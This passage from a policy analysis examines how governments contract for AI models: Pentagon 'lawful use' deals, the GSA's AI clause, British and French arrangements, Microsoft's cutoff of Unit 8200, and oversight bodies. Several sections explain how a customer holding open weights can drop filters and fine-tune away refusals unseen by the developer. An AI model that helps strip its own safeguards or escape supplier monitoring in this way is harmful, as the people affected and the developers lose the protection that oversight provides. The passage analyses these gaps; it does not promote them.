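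In a letter of July 6, US senator Warren (2026) asked Hegseth why he had chosen Reflection, a startup backed by Nvidia, when it had not publicly released any AI model. She also asked for the full text of all eight agreements, whether they were identical, and how they differed from what xAI had signed in February. She wrote that the Pentagon had given no details beyond the permission for lawful use.

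| Supplier | Permission, as reported or announced | Changes to the model or its filters | Supplier's ability to see use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | "any lawful government purpose" | Google must help adjust settings and filters | Not disclosed |
| SpaceX (xAI) | "all lawful use" | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Nvidia | No limits beyond US law | Not disclosed | No clear monitoring mechanism |
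| Reflection | "lawful operational use" | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle | "lawful operational use" | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, said it would be "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Using several suppliers is ordinary good sense in procurement, but it also reduces a lab's leverage after delivery, which is mostly the power to withhold its next model. If seven other suppliers are already on the same networks, a lab that withdraws over a use it objects to won't inconvenience the Pentagon much.

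### When the Pentagon holds the weights

Michael also described working with open-source suppliers as a new effort for the department. According to TechSpot, Nvidia's agreement centers on Nemotron, a family of open models for software agents that carry out multi-step tasks. Reflection is also set to supply open models. The Associated Press reported that Michael wants an "American alternative" to China's open models.

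With an open-weight model, the Pentagon doesn't need a clause like Google's. Its staff can copy the weights onto a classified machine and leave out any filters that come with them. If the model declines too many requests, they can collect a few thousand of those requests, write the answers they want and fine-tune the model on the pairs. The developer doesn't have to help, and nothing would alert it to the work.

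Running and retraining its own copy of a model has advantages for the military. Classified training data can stay in the government's hands, which reduces the risk that it will leak through a company's other products. No supplier can withdraw the model or replace it with one that behaves differently. This removes much of the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, the fear that a company might interfere with software the military depends on, although a flaw hidden in the original weights could survive retraining.

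When the Pentagon fine-tunes a model alone, only its own testers can catch mistakes. If a lab did the fine-tuning, its safety staff could at least test whether the model had become too willing to help with other dangerous requests.

The developer's only remaining safeguard is the license, which sets the terms for using the weights, and a license is hard to enforce against the US government. The developer would first have to discover the violation on a network it cannot access. If it sued for copyright infringement, 28 U.S.C. § 1498 would generally limit it to money damages, so it could not get a court order to stop the use. Nvidia has reportedly given up this safeguard by agreeing not to apply restrictive licenses to the Pentagon.

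In two documented cases, developers fine-tuned Meta's Llama for military use. Scale AI had Meta's approval, while the Chinese developers of ChatBIT violated the license but were still able to fine-tune the model.

OpenAI could rely only on its usage policy in the Pentagon drone-swarm trial that involved its open models, apparently the same contest Google left. Contractors who had downloaded the weights could have retrained the model and connected it to the drones without OpenAI's knowledge, and OpenAI would have had to ask them what they had done.

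## What US civilian agencies require of the models they buy

Civilian agencies buy the same labs' models for tax, health and other unclassified work, under rules that are mostly public. In March 2026, the government's main civilian purchasing agency drafted a contract clause, also public, that went about as far as the Pentagon's demands and in one respect further. The agency later withdrew much of it.

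### The 2025 order on ideological bias

Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles" (Federal Register, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, 2025). The truth-seeking principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The ideological neutrality principle forbids it to favor "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). One of the order's examples is a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in the images it made.

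The neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. The order lets suppliers meet this requirement by disclosing the model's system instructions, specifications or test results. A lab whose instructions favored one side of the affirmative action debate could arguably keep them if it showed them to the agency, though the agency might then buy a different model.

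The White House budget office put the order into practice that December with *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It requires agencies to request four things from every supplier: the acceptable use policy, a "card" summarizing the model's training, risks and test scores, user guides, and a way to report biased answers. An agency that wants more assurance can also request the system instructions on handling incomplete or contradictory information, the types of output that filters block, the supplier's own bias tests, and any changes made to comply with foreign regulations. It can ask resellers what instructions, classifiers or fine-tuning they have added. Their answers could reveal customization to the agency, but the guidance does not require anyone to publish them.

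Agencies are supposed to avoid demanding model weights where practicable, so labs can generally keep them private. The guidance does not require any lab to retrain a model either, but the penalties put pressure on labs to change their models. An agency can end the contract if the supplier refuses to correct a violation, and the order makes the supplier pay for removing the model.

Hickok (2026) objected in Lawfare, a legal publication, that the guidance lets suppliers evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to weak scrutiny. The first criticism is fair, because most of the evidence an agency receives comes from the company selling the model. Vought asked agencies to add the new terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them, so a contract can keep its old terms only until it is extended.

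The guidance also covers the military departments, but it exempts national security systems and only encourages agencies to apply it there. An Army payroll office would have to apply the principles to a chatbot it buys, while an intelligence unit on a classified network would not. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

### Nearly free models on ordinary terms

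In August and September 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the rest of the government, arranged cheap access to five companies' models through its OneGov program.

| Company | Product | Price | Original term |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 per agency | One year |
| Anthropic | Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government | $1 per agency | Up to one year |
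| Google | Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | Through 2026 |
| xAI | Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast | $0.42 per agency | 18 months |
| Meta | Llama | Free | Meta's public license |

A GSA spokesperson said in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT* that ChatGPT Enterprise had previously cost agencies $191 per user per year. Some of the deals included help as well as software. GSA (2025) said in its announcement of the xAI agreement that the company would assign dedicated engineers to agencies.

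The labs' ordinary usage policies probably applied under these agreements. GSA mentioned no exceptions to them when it announced the deals with OpenAI (GSA, 2025) and Anthropic (GSA, 2025). The products were close to what companies buy. The GSA spokesperson said agencies would get "the same version of ChatGPT", and Anthropic promised "the same advanced AI" that the private sector was using in *Offering expanded Claude access across all three branches of the U.S. government* (2025). (Claude for Government, which handles sensitive but unclassified work, is a different product from Claude Gov.) An individual agency could still have negotiated an unannounced exception.

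Meta's arrangement needed no negotiation because anyone can download Llama, though agencies still have to accept the license. They "retain full control over data processing and storage", according to Meta's *Accelerating AI Adoption Across the Federal Government* (2025).

Since the labs were selling agencies more or less their commercial products, a purchasing rule could also affect other customers, even though the executive order says the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market. A lab that retrains its model to satisfy federal buyers has to either give everyone the new model or pay to maintain a separate government version.

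### The draft clause of March 2026

GSA released a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on March 6, a week after the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic. It would have let agencies use a model "for any lawful Government purpose", much as Hegseth's January memorandum required for the Pentagon. The clause would have overridden any conflicting supplier policy or commercial terms. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *AI for Government* (2026) that it would override even license terms the government had already accepted.

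Unlike the memorandum, the draft also covered the model's behavior. The system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". This duty did not require the supplier to retrain the model or alter its weights.

The draft did not define "discretionary". A refusal required by law would presumably not count. It is much less clear how the word would apply to a refusal to explain how a nerve agent works. That refusal is largely the lab's own choice, and a public-health agency might have a lawful reason to want it lifted.

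Under the draft, the government owned its prompts, the model's answers and the logs. Suppliers could not use them to improve models for other customers. An "eyes off" rule allowed a supplier's staff to read this data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident, and the government could see a log of each access. The rule would have helped protect the tax and medical records that agencies handle. But a lab that wanted to read prompts for signs of misuse would have had to argue that this was strictly necessary.

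The government would also have owned anything developed specifically for it, including fine-tuned models. The draft let the supplier keep the base model but barred it from selling the fine-tuned version to anyone else and required it to delete its copies when the contract ended. This division is awkward because a fine-tuned model is the base model's weights with some changes, and the draft did not explain how to separate the government's property from the supplier's.

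Suppliers had to report certain changes within seven days of identifying them, including any that increased bias or weakened "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints". They also had to make reasonable efforts to give agencies 30 days to try a major new version before the old one was withdrawn, or 15 days for a minor one. A new version that refused more requests would not clearly have triggered the seven-day notice, so the trial would have been an agency's best chance to discover the change. The government could also test the live system at any time with its own benchmarks, which it did not have to show the supplier.

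### One request under both sets of terms

A civilian law-enforcement agency might buy phone-location records and ask Claude which devices were near three warehouses on the same nights. The agency's lawyers might conclude that the search is legal, but Anthropic's usage policy would still ban it if it counts as domestic surveillance.

Under the ordinary policy, the request breaks the agency's agreement even though it is lawful. Claude may refuse because of its training, or a classifier may flag the prompt. If Anthropic runs the service, it can warn the agency or suspend its account. The agency can then ask for an exception, try another lab's model or have an analyst do the work by hand.

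Under the draft clause, the agency would not have been in breach, because the clause's permission for any lawful purpose would have overridden Anthropic's conflicting ban. If a classifier or a system instruction were blocking the search, Anthropic would have had to remove the block for this customer, since it could do that without changing the weights. Claude would then have produced the list of devices, and the "eyes off" rule would have made it unlikely that anyone at Anthropic would ever find out.

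If the refusal comes from Claude's training, the outcome is uncertain. Anthropic would probably have to try new instructions, or perhaps offer another existing version. If Claude still refused, Anthropic could cite the sentence that excuses it from retraining the model. The agency could reply that the sentence rules out only one remedy, and that a model that refuses still violates the clause. Anthropic's reading seems to fit the text better, because a duty that only retraining could satisfy would amount to a duty to retrain. The agency could stop using Claude under either reading.

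The draft would therefore have removed limits set by a policy or a filter, but would probably have left trained refusals in place. It gave labs a reason to train any limit they cared about into the model's weights, where it is harder to adjust for one customer with a legitimate need.

The draft also allowed a supplier and an agency to revise the license and data terms for a particular order, so Anthropic could have asked to restore its surveillance ban, and the agency could have declined. A reseller would have been in a worse position, because the draft made it responsible for the lab's compliance even though it could not change the lab's model.

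### Comments and the final clause

The first draft alarmed suppliers. The law firm Holland & Knight called the draft's obligations "substantial and wide-ranging" in Letson, Fuentes and colleagues' *GSA's Proposed AI Clause* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argued in its formal comment, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that the draft had serious deficiencies and would undermine both its own aims and the president's AI policy.

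GSA published a narrower version in June. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), it narrowed the license, which had covered any lawful government purpose, and required the government to give a supplier notice and a chance to fix problems before terminating the contract for cause. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower license but still objected to the ownership terms and to "unworkable" duties for developers of open-weight models, who may have no contract with the company using their model. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

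Civil-liberties groups, including EFF and the Center for Democracy & Technology, focused on the "unbiased AI principles". GSA removed most references to these principles from the final clause, and Tillipman, a procurement law specialist, responded "Hallelujah" (Will, *‘Hallelujah’*, 2026). The executive order still applies, so GSA could soften the requirement but not abolish it.

The final clause took effect on October 19, 2026, as a "class deviation", a policy that GSA can apply before it completes formal rulemaking. Contracting officers can also add the clause to existing contracts. GSA planned to include it in its main catalog of government-wide contracts in November, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

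Suppliers must now use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model for accuracy and objectivity, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. This covers the model's training, but labs would want most of what it asks for anyway. The policy keeps the requirement for seven-day notice of weaker guardrails. The government can suspend use of a model at any time and test it for "unsolicited ideological content", among other things.

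Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, supports testing for bias but told Will that she did not know what that phrase meant. She worried that officials could label content they disliked as ideological and then refuse to work with the supplier. Her concern is reasonable because the clause also lets the government test for any other factor it chooses. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said officials could still put some pressure on suppliers, but much less than under the earlier drafts.

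GSA may also have dropped the ban on refusals. The ban was in the same paragraph as the license that GSA narrowed in June, and Will mentioned neither in a detailed account of the final terms. The final clause still overrides any supplier policy that conflicts with it. But if the clause no longer permits every lawful use, a supplier's ban on surveillance would conflict with little in it, so Anthropic's policy would probably bind the agency again in the warehouse example.

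New OneGov agreements are bringing the GSA terms into the labs' direct deals. GSA announced that OpenAI's new agreement incorporates them. It replaces the company's $1 offer with a 50 percent discount for 27 months from October 2026. Anthropic followed on October 27, eight months after Trump's order against using its technology, with a 40 percent discount on Claude and no minimum purchase (Wilkinson 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

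## Agreements with governments outside the United States

Britain has signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. The French armed forces have a contract with Mistral AI, a Paris company, and OpenAI runs a program to adapt ChatGPT for individual countries. None of these arrangements has led to a public dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In Israel, however, Microsoft cut off services to a military customer over surveillance, enforcing its terms even though it could not monitor compliance with them.

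### Britain's memoranda

Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, signed the first memorandum on February 13, 2025. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology [DSIT], 2025) outlines the two sides' plans to explore how AI could help people find government information and services online, and to continue joint research with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. It does not mention defense, changes to Claude or limits on the government's use of Claude.

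The OpenAI memorandum followed in July and has a wider scope. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) lists "justice, defence and security, and education technology" among the areas in which the partners may develop "sovereign solutions". It also raises the possibility of a new program for sharing technical information with the AI Security Institute. It does not address the main issues in the Pentagon's negotiations, such as whether a ministry could have a version that refuses less and who would read the ministry's prompts.

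Both memoranda end with a clause describing them as "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements". Britain therefore could not sue OpenAI if it stopped sharing technical information, and OpenAI could not rely on the memorandum against a ministry that misused a model. Any enforceable terms would have to be in a later contract.

The best-known contract to follow is a civilian one, for which the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) chose Anthropic to help build and test an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website. The assistant will start by helping people find work and training. No British defense contract with Anthropic or OpenAI appears to be public.

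British forces could still be using the labs' models through another company's product. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement*, a notice published in January 2026, is for Palantir software that supports "live operational decision making" at several levels of classification. If Claude reached Britain's classified systems through Palantir, as it first reached the Pentagon's, Anthropic might have no direct contract with the ministry.

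Britain is also paying to make its AI suppliers easier to replace. On December 2, 2026, the government announced the first two winners of a scheme to buy from British AI companies (Cabinet Office, *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, 2026). Arondite will receive £3.1 million to let the armed forces swap models from different suppliers without changing the systems around them, according to Military Technologies' *First Sovereign AI procurement contracts go to Arondite and Doubleword* (2026), an AI-written summary of the announcement. Doubleword will host open-weight models for the government on British infrastructure for 18 months. Like the Pentagon's use of several suppliers, these contracts reduce any one lab's leverage.

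The UK Ministry of Defence may not know much about its own staff's use of AI. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reported from a freedom-of-information request that the ministry keeps no central record of AI use in these documents and leaves individual staff to verify what the software produces. A supplier that asked the ministry how officials were using its model on policy documents probably wouldn't get a complete answer, even from someone who wanted to give one.

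### Mistral and the French armed forces

The French arrangement is a contract that began with a cooperation protocol Mistral signed in March 2025 with AMIAD, the defense ministry's AI agency. According to the Ministère des Armées' *Inauguration par le ministre des Armées du pôle recherche de l'Agence ministérielle* (2025), the partners would research robotics, automation and models that run on board equipment, and adapt some of Mistral's products for French defense. At the inauguration, the minister also made official an AMIAD project to develop autonomous robots that operate in packs. The press release mentions no limits on use.

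France's armed forces ministry awarded Mistral AI a three-year framework agreement of undisclosed value in December 2025, according to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*. All the armed forces and several public bodies can use it, Marchandon (2026) reported for Reuters in *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*. One of these bodies is the Atomic Energy Commission, whose military division designs France's nuclear warheads.

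Mistral said that its products would run "on France's own infrastructure" and that it would fine-tune models on defense data for operational needs, which means changing the models' weights. The company hasn't said whether AMIAD may also retrain the models itself, though AMIAD would hardly need permission to retrain Mistral's open-weight models.

Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) prohibits content related to activities with a high risk of physical harm, "such as weapons development, military and warfare". OpenAI deleted almost the same words from its own policy in January 2024. Mistral's policy does not apply to its open-source models or to products on a customer's or partner's infrastructure. A French naval officer could therefore plan a mission with a Mistral model on the ministry's servers without breaking the policy, but would probably break it by entering the same prompt into Le Chat,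 Mistral's public chatbot.

Monitoring also depends on where the model runs. Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025) allow the company to check traffic by automated means when a customer uses its servers. The standard terms for customers' own machines, which Mistral AI (2026) updated in March, rely on reports and audits instead. Customers who pay by the number of users, pages or machines send a count every quarter. Customers must tell Mistral immediately if someone may have gained unauthorized access to the weights. Mistral may also audit a customer once a year, with ten business days' notice and access to the customer's premises and computers.

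Anthropic has never described having an audit right like this over Claude Gov. It is not known whether the French contract includes one, and it seems unlikely that a military would let a software company's auditors into its computing center. The auditors could check for little beyond users who hadn't been paid for and unauthorized copies, since the usage policy mostly doesn't apply on a customer's own machines. One clause requires customers who generate audio to follow the usage policy even on their own machines, which seems to conflict with the policy's exclusion of those machines. The standard terms also include duties to report serious incidents with the most powerful models, but those duties follow from AI laws, and the EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

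Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026) that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business." He argued that a defense ministry has far more legitimacy to make those choices than a technology supplier, and that Mistral's responsibility is to choose whom it works with. Defense brings in 10 to 15 percent of Mistral's revenue, and the company has active contracts with the armies of France, Singapore and Luxembourg.

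This is close to Hegseth's argument against a supplier's veto, but Mensch makes it more consistently than the Pentagon did, because he accepts that a supplier may decline a customer. He also avoids promising limits that nobody can check. The weakness of his position is that everything depends on the supplier's initial decision to accept the customer. A government can change after an election, and a model already on its servers will keep working for the next one. Mensch said that Mistral always deploys its systems "in environments where we can unplug them", but he was answering a question about runaway AI, and the ministry would presumably control the shutdown of a model running on its own infrastructure.

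The known uses have moved closer to combat. In early 2026, Army Recognition thought the deal's value lay in faster staff work "rather than automating lethal action", though it acknowledged that its list of likely army uses was an inference. *Un véritable changement de paradigme* (Thierry, 2026), an October interview with AMIAD's deputy technical director, lists uses in drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and Pendragon, a robot unit. The French verb for what Mistral's AI does with Pendragon, *piloter*, can mean steering the robots or only managing the project. Mensch does not object to the AI steering robots. AFP reported that smaller Mistral models could go into drones and other weapons.

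In June 2026 France's armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, designated defense AI an "essential security interest", which allows exceptional purchasing procedures under EU law. With these procedures, some purchases could take weeks instead of months, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). The ministry defines defense AI as AI built into systems that allow the use or suppression of force, so the status covers weapons more clearly than office software. The ministry also wants to control "the dependencies to which it consents", which is why it keeps the models on French machines.

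France is also seeking AI from sources other than Mistral. Its arms procurement agency is rewriting its contract clauses to force suppliers to build open systems that can take in AI from start-ups and from AMIAD, according to La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026). A larger project involving Mistral, the command system Arcadia, failed to win European funding that autumn because it was, in La Lettre's words, "too typically French".

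### OpenAI's program for countries

OpenAI for Countries, which began in May 2025, mostly covers civilian services. In coordination with the US government, OpenAI offers to help partner countries build data centers and to supply customized versions of ChatGPT. It set an initial goal of ten projects. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, described the division of labor at a panel that Fortune (2025) covered: "We'll provide the engine, and they're going to be providing the steering."

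OpenAI's written rules give governments much less control over how the model behaves than that. *Our approach to localization*, which OpenAI linked from the program's page in February 2026, describes adapting a single global model to local needs. In the pilot in Estonia, students use a version of ChatGPT that incorporates the national curriculum and local teaching methods. OpenAI could make such changes largely through instructions and reference material, without changing the model's weights, although it may also use other methods.

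The limits come from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how its models should behave. Its "red-line principles" rule out using the models for mass surveillance, persecution or weapons of mass destruction, or using them to erode people's participation in civic life. In ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products, localization may not override any rule above the level of a "guideline", the most easily changed kind of rule. Many guidelines concern tone and style.

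Suppose an education ministry wants ChatGPT to teach its history syllabus. Under these rules, the ministry could choose the topics, examples and reading level, but it could not have the model deny a well-documented massacre that the syllabus omits.

The rule on localization has an exception for legal compliance, and the government asking for a national version also writes the law. If parliament made it a crime to describe the massacre, the ministry could return with the same request as a legal requirement. OpenAI can't avoid this problem entirely, since any company that operates in a country has to obey its laws or leave. Refusing to offer the product there is probably its only firm protection against a government determined to change the facts in its version.

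OpenAI's stricter promises also cover only its own products. It has committed never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity "in first-party deployments like ChatGPT". It encourages companies and agencies that build on its models to follow the same principles, but requires them only to follow its usage policy. A ministry that bought access through an API and built its own assistant would write its own system instructions. The country's citizens might not know that this assistant follows different rules from ChatGPT.

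The localization rules cover a fair amount of what a chatbot for Estonian students may change, but they offer little guidance on a version for a foreign military. Military work falls under OpenAI's usage policy, and the company does not have to publish exceptions to that policy, so the public can learn almost nothing about what a defense ministry may have changed in its version.

The red line on mass surveillance is broader than the corresponding limits in OpenAI's other documents. It has no words like "intentionally" or "unconstrained", which narrow the limit in the Pentagon contract, and it isn't restricted to people inside the customer's own country. OpenAI has not explained which wording applies when a government buys a model for intelligence work. Storing prompts in a local data center also does not determine whether OpenAI, the government or neither may read them for monitoring.

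### Microsoft and the Israeli military

On August 6, 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, had been storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud since 2022. The calls came from Gaza and the West Bank, and much of the archive was in a data center in the Netherlands.

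Microsoft had already announced in May 2025, after months of employee protests, that its own staff and an outside firm had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It conceded that it could not see how customers use its software on their own servers. After the August report, it ordered another review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling.

On September 25 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had "ceased and disabled" a set of services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry. He did not name the unit, which the Guardian identified as Unit 8200. Smith wrote that Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians and that its standard terms prohibit such use.

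The reviewers based this decision on Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They did not read anything the customer had stored because, Smith said, Microsoft had committed to protecting its customers' privacy. The company's records supported parts of the Guardian's story, including details of how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and its use of AI services.

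Billing records can reveal a lot, but only to someone who already suspects something. A supplier might see a customer's storage grow from 500 to 5,000 terabytes in two years while its purchases of automatic transcription grow just as fast. That pattern fits an archive of intercepted calls, but it also fits an emergency service that records and transcribes every call it receives. The bill doesn't show whose voices are on the recordings or whether they consented. Emails can provide some of the missing information if the customer told the supplier's engineers what it was building.

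In this case the suspicion came from journalists. Smith thanked the Guardian for its reporting and acknowledged that some of the paper's sources had information Microsoft could not access. The earlier review had ended four months before without any such action. Microsoft may already have had most of the relevant invoices, but reporters with sources inside Israeli intelligence were the ones who revealed what the storage was for.

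Microsoft disabled particular subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, but did not end its business with the ministry. Smith wrote that the company's cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. Microsoft also could not access any software that the military was running on its own machines.

Microsoft's decision probably didn't stop the surveillance. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the archive out of the Dutch data center within days of the first story, and that intelligence sources said it planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. The unit had therefore started to leave before Microsoft acted. The decision still made things harder for the unit, since moving an archive of that size is slow and expensive, and it showed other customers that Microsoft might act.

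A supplier can sometimes enforce terms even when it cannot monitor compliance, but Microsoft had two advantages that the AI labs mostly lack on classified networks. It ran the servers, so it had its own records of consumption and could shut the services off. Also, someone outside the company found out what the customer was doing. Anthropic has neither such records nor a way to shut off Claude Gov. Mistral, if its standard terms apply, would receive at most a quarterly count of users. For OpenAI's models on Azure, any such records would belong to Microsoft.

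The customer's power over the supplier also matters. Israel's defense ministry could switch suppliers, but it could not shut Microsoft out of the American market. A supplier that found the same kind of archive in a Pentagon account would have to weigh the risk of being excluded, as Anthropic was, before turning off any services.

### What these governments disclose

Far more is known about the Pentagon's terms than about France's or Britain's. The Pentagon disclosed little of this information itself. Most of it came from lawsuits by The Intercept and Anthropic and from clauses that OpenAI published to defend its deal.

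Britain routinely publishes the basic facts of many defense contracts, though sometimes late. The defense ministry decided on April 1, 2026, to award Microsoft a £13.3 million contract for access to the company's threat analysis center, and the notice appeared on August 7, according to the UK Defence Journal. The supplier, price and dates help a reporter work out what to ask for. American procurement records offer much the same information, but a reader can't tell from these facts in either country whether the supplier may read prompts or must loosen a filter.

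France has disclosed less than either of the other two countries. The ministry announced who may use Mistral's models and which agency is in charge, but not the price. Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) is a single paragraph that largely repeats the research themes from the protocol of March 2025. The exceptional purchasing procedures that Vautrin announced in June will probably produce even fewer public documents, since governments generally use such exceptions to avoid an open competition.

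## Who outside the contract can check what was agreed and done

The labs can see little of what happens on classified networks, so someone else would usually have to catch a breach of the terms. Pentagon testers and investigators can access those networks, and Congress can demand documents and change the law. Reporters, government testing institutes and state regulators have much less access, though reporters have uncovered much of what is known.

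### Testers, lawyers and investigators inside the Pentagon

The Pentagon's operational testing office checks whether weapons and other systems work under realistic conditions, and it reports to Congress as well as to the secretary. Its testers have security clearances and could compare what one of OpenAI's "Mission Models" refuses to do with what the public ChatGPT refuses. They could also check whether training a model to discuss airstrikes had made it more willing to help with nerve agents.

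The office has few people for such work. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it cut to 46 staff, about half its previous size. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The office also focuses on large weapons programs, so it may never review a chatbot bought through a prototype agreement. It does not appear to have published a test of the government version of any lab's model.

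The California court found that the Pentagon tests each new Claude model before deploying it. The Pentagon does this mainly to see whether the model does the work well, and a team that wants a useful model has little reason to look for requests the model should have refused.

Autonomous weapons get an additional review. Under the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, senior officials must approve such a weapon before development and again before the military fields it. One of the officials who approve development is Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He also negotiated with Anthropic, so the review is not fully independent of the people who buy the models. The deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

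The senior review generally doesn't apply to weapons whose targets a person selects or to software that only gives advice. If a model ranked 200 possible targets and an officer approved them one after another, the reviewers would probably never see the model, even though it had largely determined what the military struck. The Pentagon doesn't routinely publish the reviewers' decisions, so outsiders can't tell how strict the reviewers are.

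Military lawyers matter more under the 2026 agreements because, when a contract permits any lawful use, their opinion on what is lawful is often the only remaining limit. They can see the operation and advise a commander against it, but they work for the same department as the commander. In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and said he did not want military lawyers to be "roadblocks". Six Democratic senators led by Mark Warner of Virginia later complained in letters of the "routine sidelining of military attorneys" during lethal operations in Latin America (U.S. Senate, 2026).

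If a model misidentified a target and civilians died, the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff would be among the people best placed to notice. In a March letter (U.S. Senate, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Hegseth of the "decimation" of the offices that do this work. Relying on reporting by Politico and ProPublica, she named the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and a team at Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East. Cuts like these make errors harder to find, whether or not a model caused them, and investigators won't discover a model's role in choosing a target if they never examine the strike.

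The Pentagon's inspector general has the strongest investigative powers in the department. Staff can read classified records and subpoena documents from contractors, so they could compare a contract's limits with the logs of what users actually did. However, the defense secretary can stop an inquiry that requires access to operational plans or intelligence matters if he decides that national security requires it. That exception covers much of what a lab's critics would most want investigated. Congress must be notified when the secretary uses it.

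The office has also lost some of its independence. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, and more than a dozen of his counterparts at other agencies. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general. Storch's successors therefore know that an unlawful removal can stand. No inspector general's report comparing the labs' contracts with the military's use of their models appears to be public.

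### What the senators asked in March 2026

Warren wrote to Hegseth and to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on March 23. She asked for the full terms that the Pentagon had offered OpenAI and Anthropic, and an explanation of how the terms differed. She also asked whether the Pentagon used AI at any stage of choosing targets, how it checked the results, and whether it ran AI on bulk data about Americans.

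She asked Altman more technical questions. She wanted to know what OpenAI's cleared staff could see of the queries, data and outputs in an environment of "strict compartmentalization", where people may know only what their task requires. OpenAI had said it could independently verify that nobody crossed its red lines, so she asked how it would determine that someone had crossed one. She also asked whether its safety researchers had to be involved before a use or could learn of it afterward, and whether they could block it.

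These answers would clear up much of the uncertainty about OpenAI's agreement. OpenAI's description of its control would be largely right if alerts go to a cleared engineer who can suspend an account within minutes, but badly misleading if the engineer instead receives a monthly count of blocked prompts. Warren also asked whether the contract's ban on "deliberate" surveillance covers data on Americans that an agency collects incidentally and searches later. Uncertainty about such data was the main weakness that critics had found in that wording.

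Warner and his colleagues wrote on March 25 to companies including OpenAI, xAI and Amazon Web Services. They asked nine questions, including which models each company supplied, at what classification level, and whether anyone had trained or tested those models for lethal autonomous warfare or bulk surveillance. They also asked whether the contract required a "human on the loop", meaning a person who watches an autonomous system and can intervene, and whether the company had agreed to any limit on telling Congress about unlawful or unethical use.

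The senators' most useful question was whether embedded engineers and other cleared staff had any way to warn "uncleared corporate leadership" about misuse. For example, an OpenAI engineer at a military headquarters might see analysts using a model to profile American protesters. If the program were classified, the engineer could not lawfully describe it to an executive without a clearance, however senior. Unless the company has a cleared executive or lawyer to receive such reports, it may be unable to act on misuse that its own employee knows about. The engineer could go to the inspector general, but that would not help the company enforce its contract.

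Recipients do not have to answer letters from individual senators. A Senate committee can issue subpoenas, but this normally takes the support of its majority, and all seven signatories belonged to the minority party. Warner's questions were due for answer by April 3 and Warren's by April 6, but no answers appear to be public. Some may exist in classified form, since Warner's group offered to accept details by classified courier. In July, Warren wrote to Hegseth asking for the full text of the eight agreements announced in May, which suggests that the March letters had brought her little information.

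Many of the questions in the letters are factual, but both sets of letters also argue that the Pentagon treated Anthropic unjustly. Warner's group asked the companies under what circumstances they would "acquiesce to any unlawful uses" of their products, which no company would answer with an example. A shorter list of factual questions, signed by members of both parties, would have been harder to ignore.

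### Rules already in the defense bills

Congress has more power through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets policy for the Pentagon. The act for fiscal year 2026 required the Pentagon to develop a standard way to assess the AI models it uses, along with department-wide guidelines for buying them, according to the Institute for Law & AI. It also required a steering committee to make policy on evaluating and governing advanced AI. The members were to be senior officials, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025).

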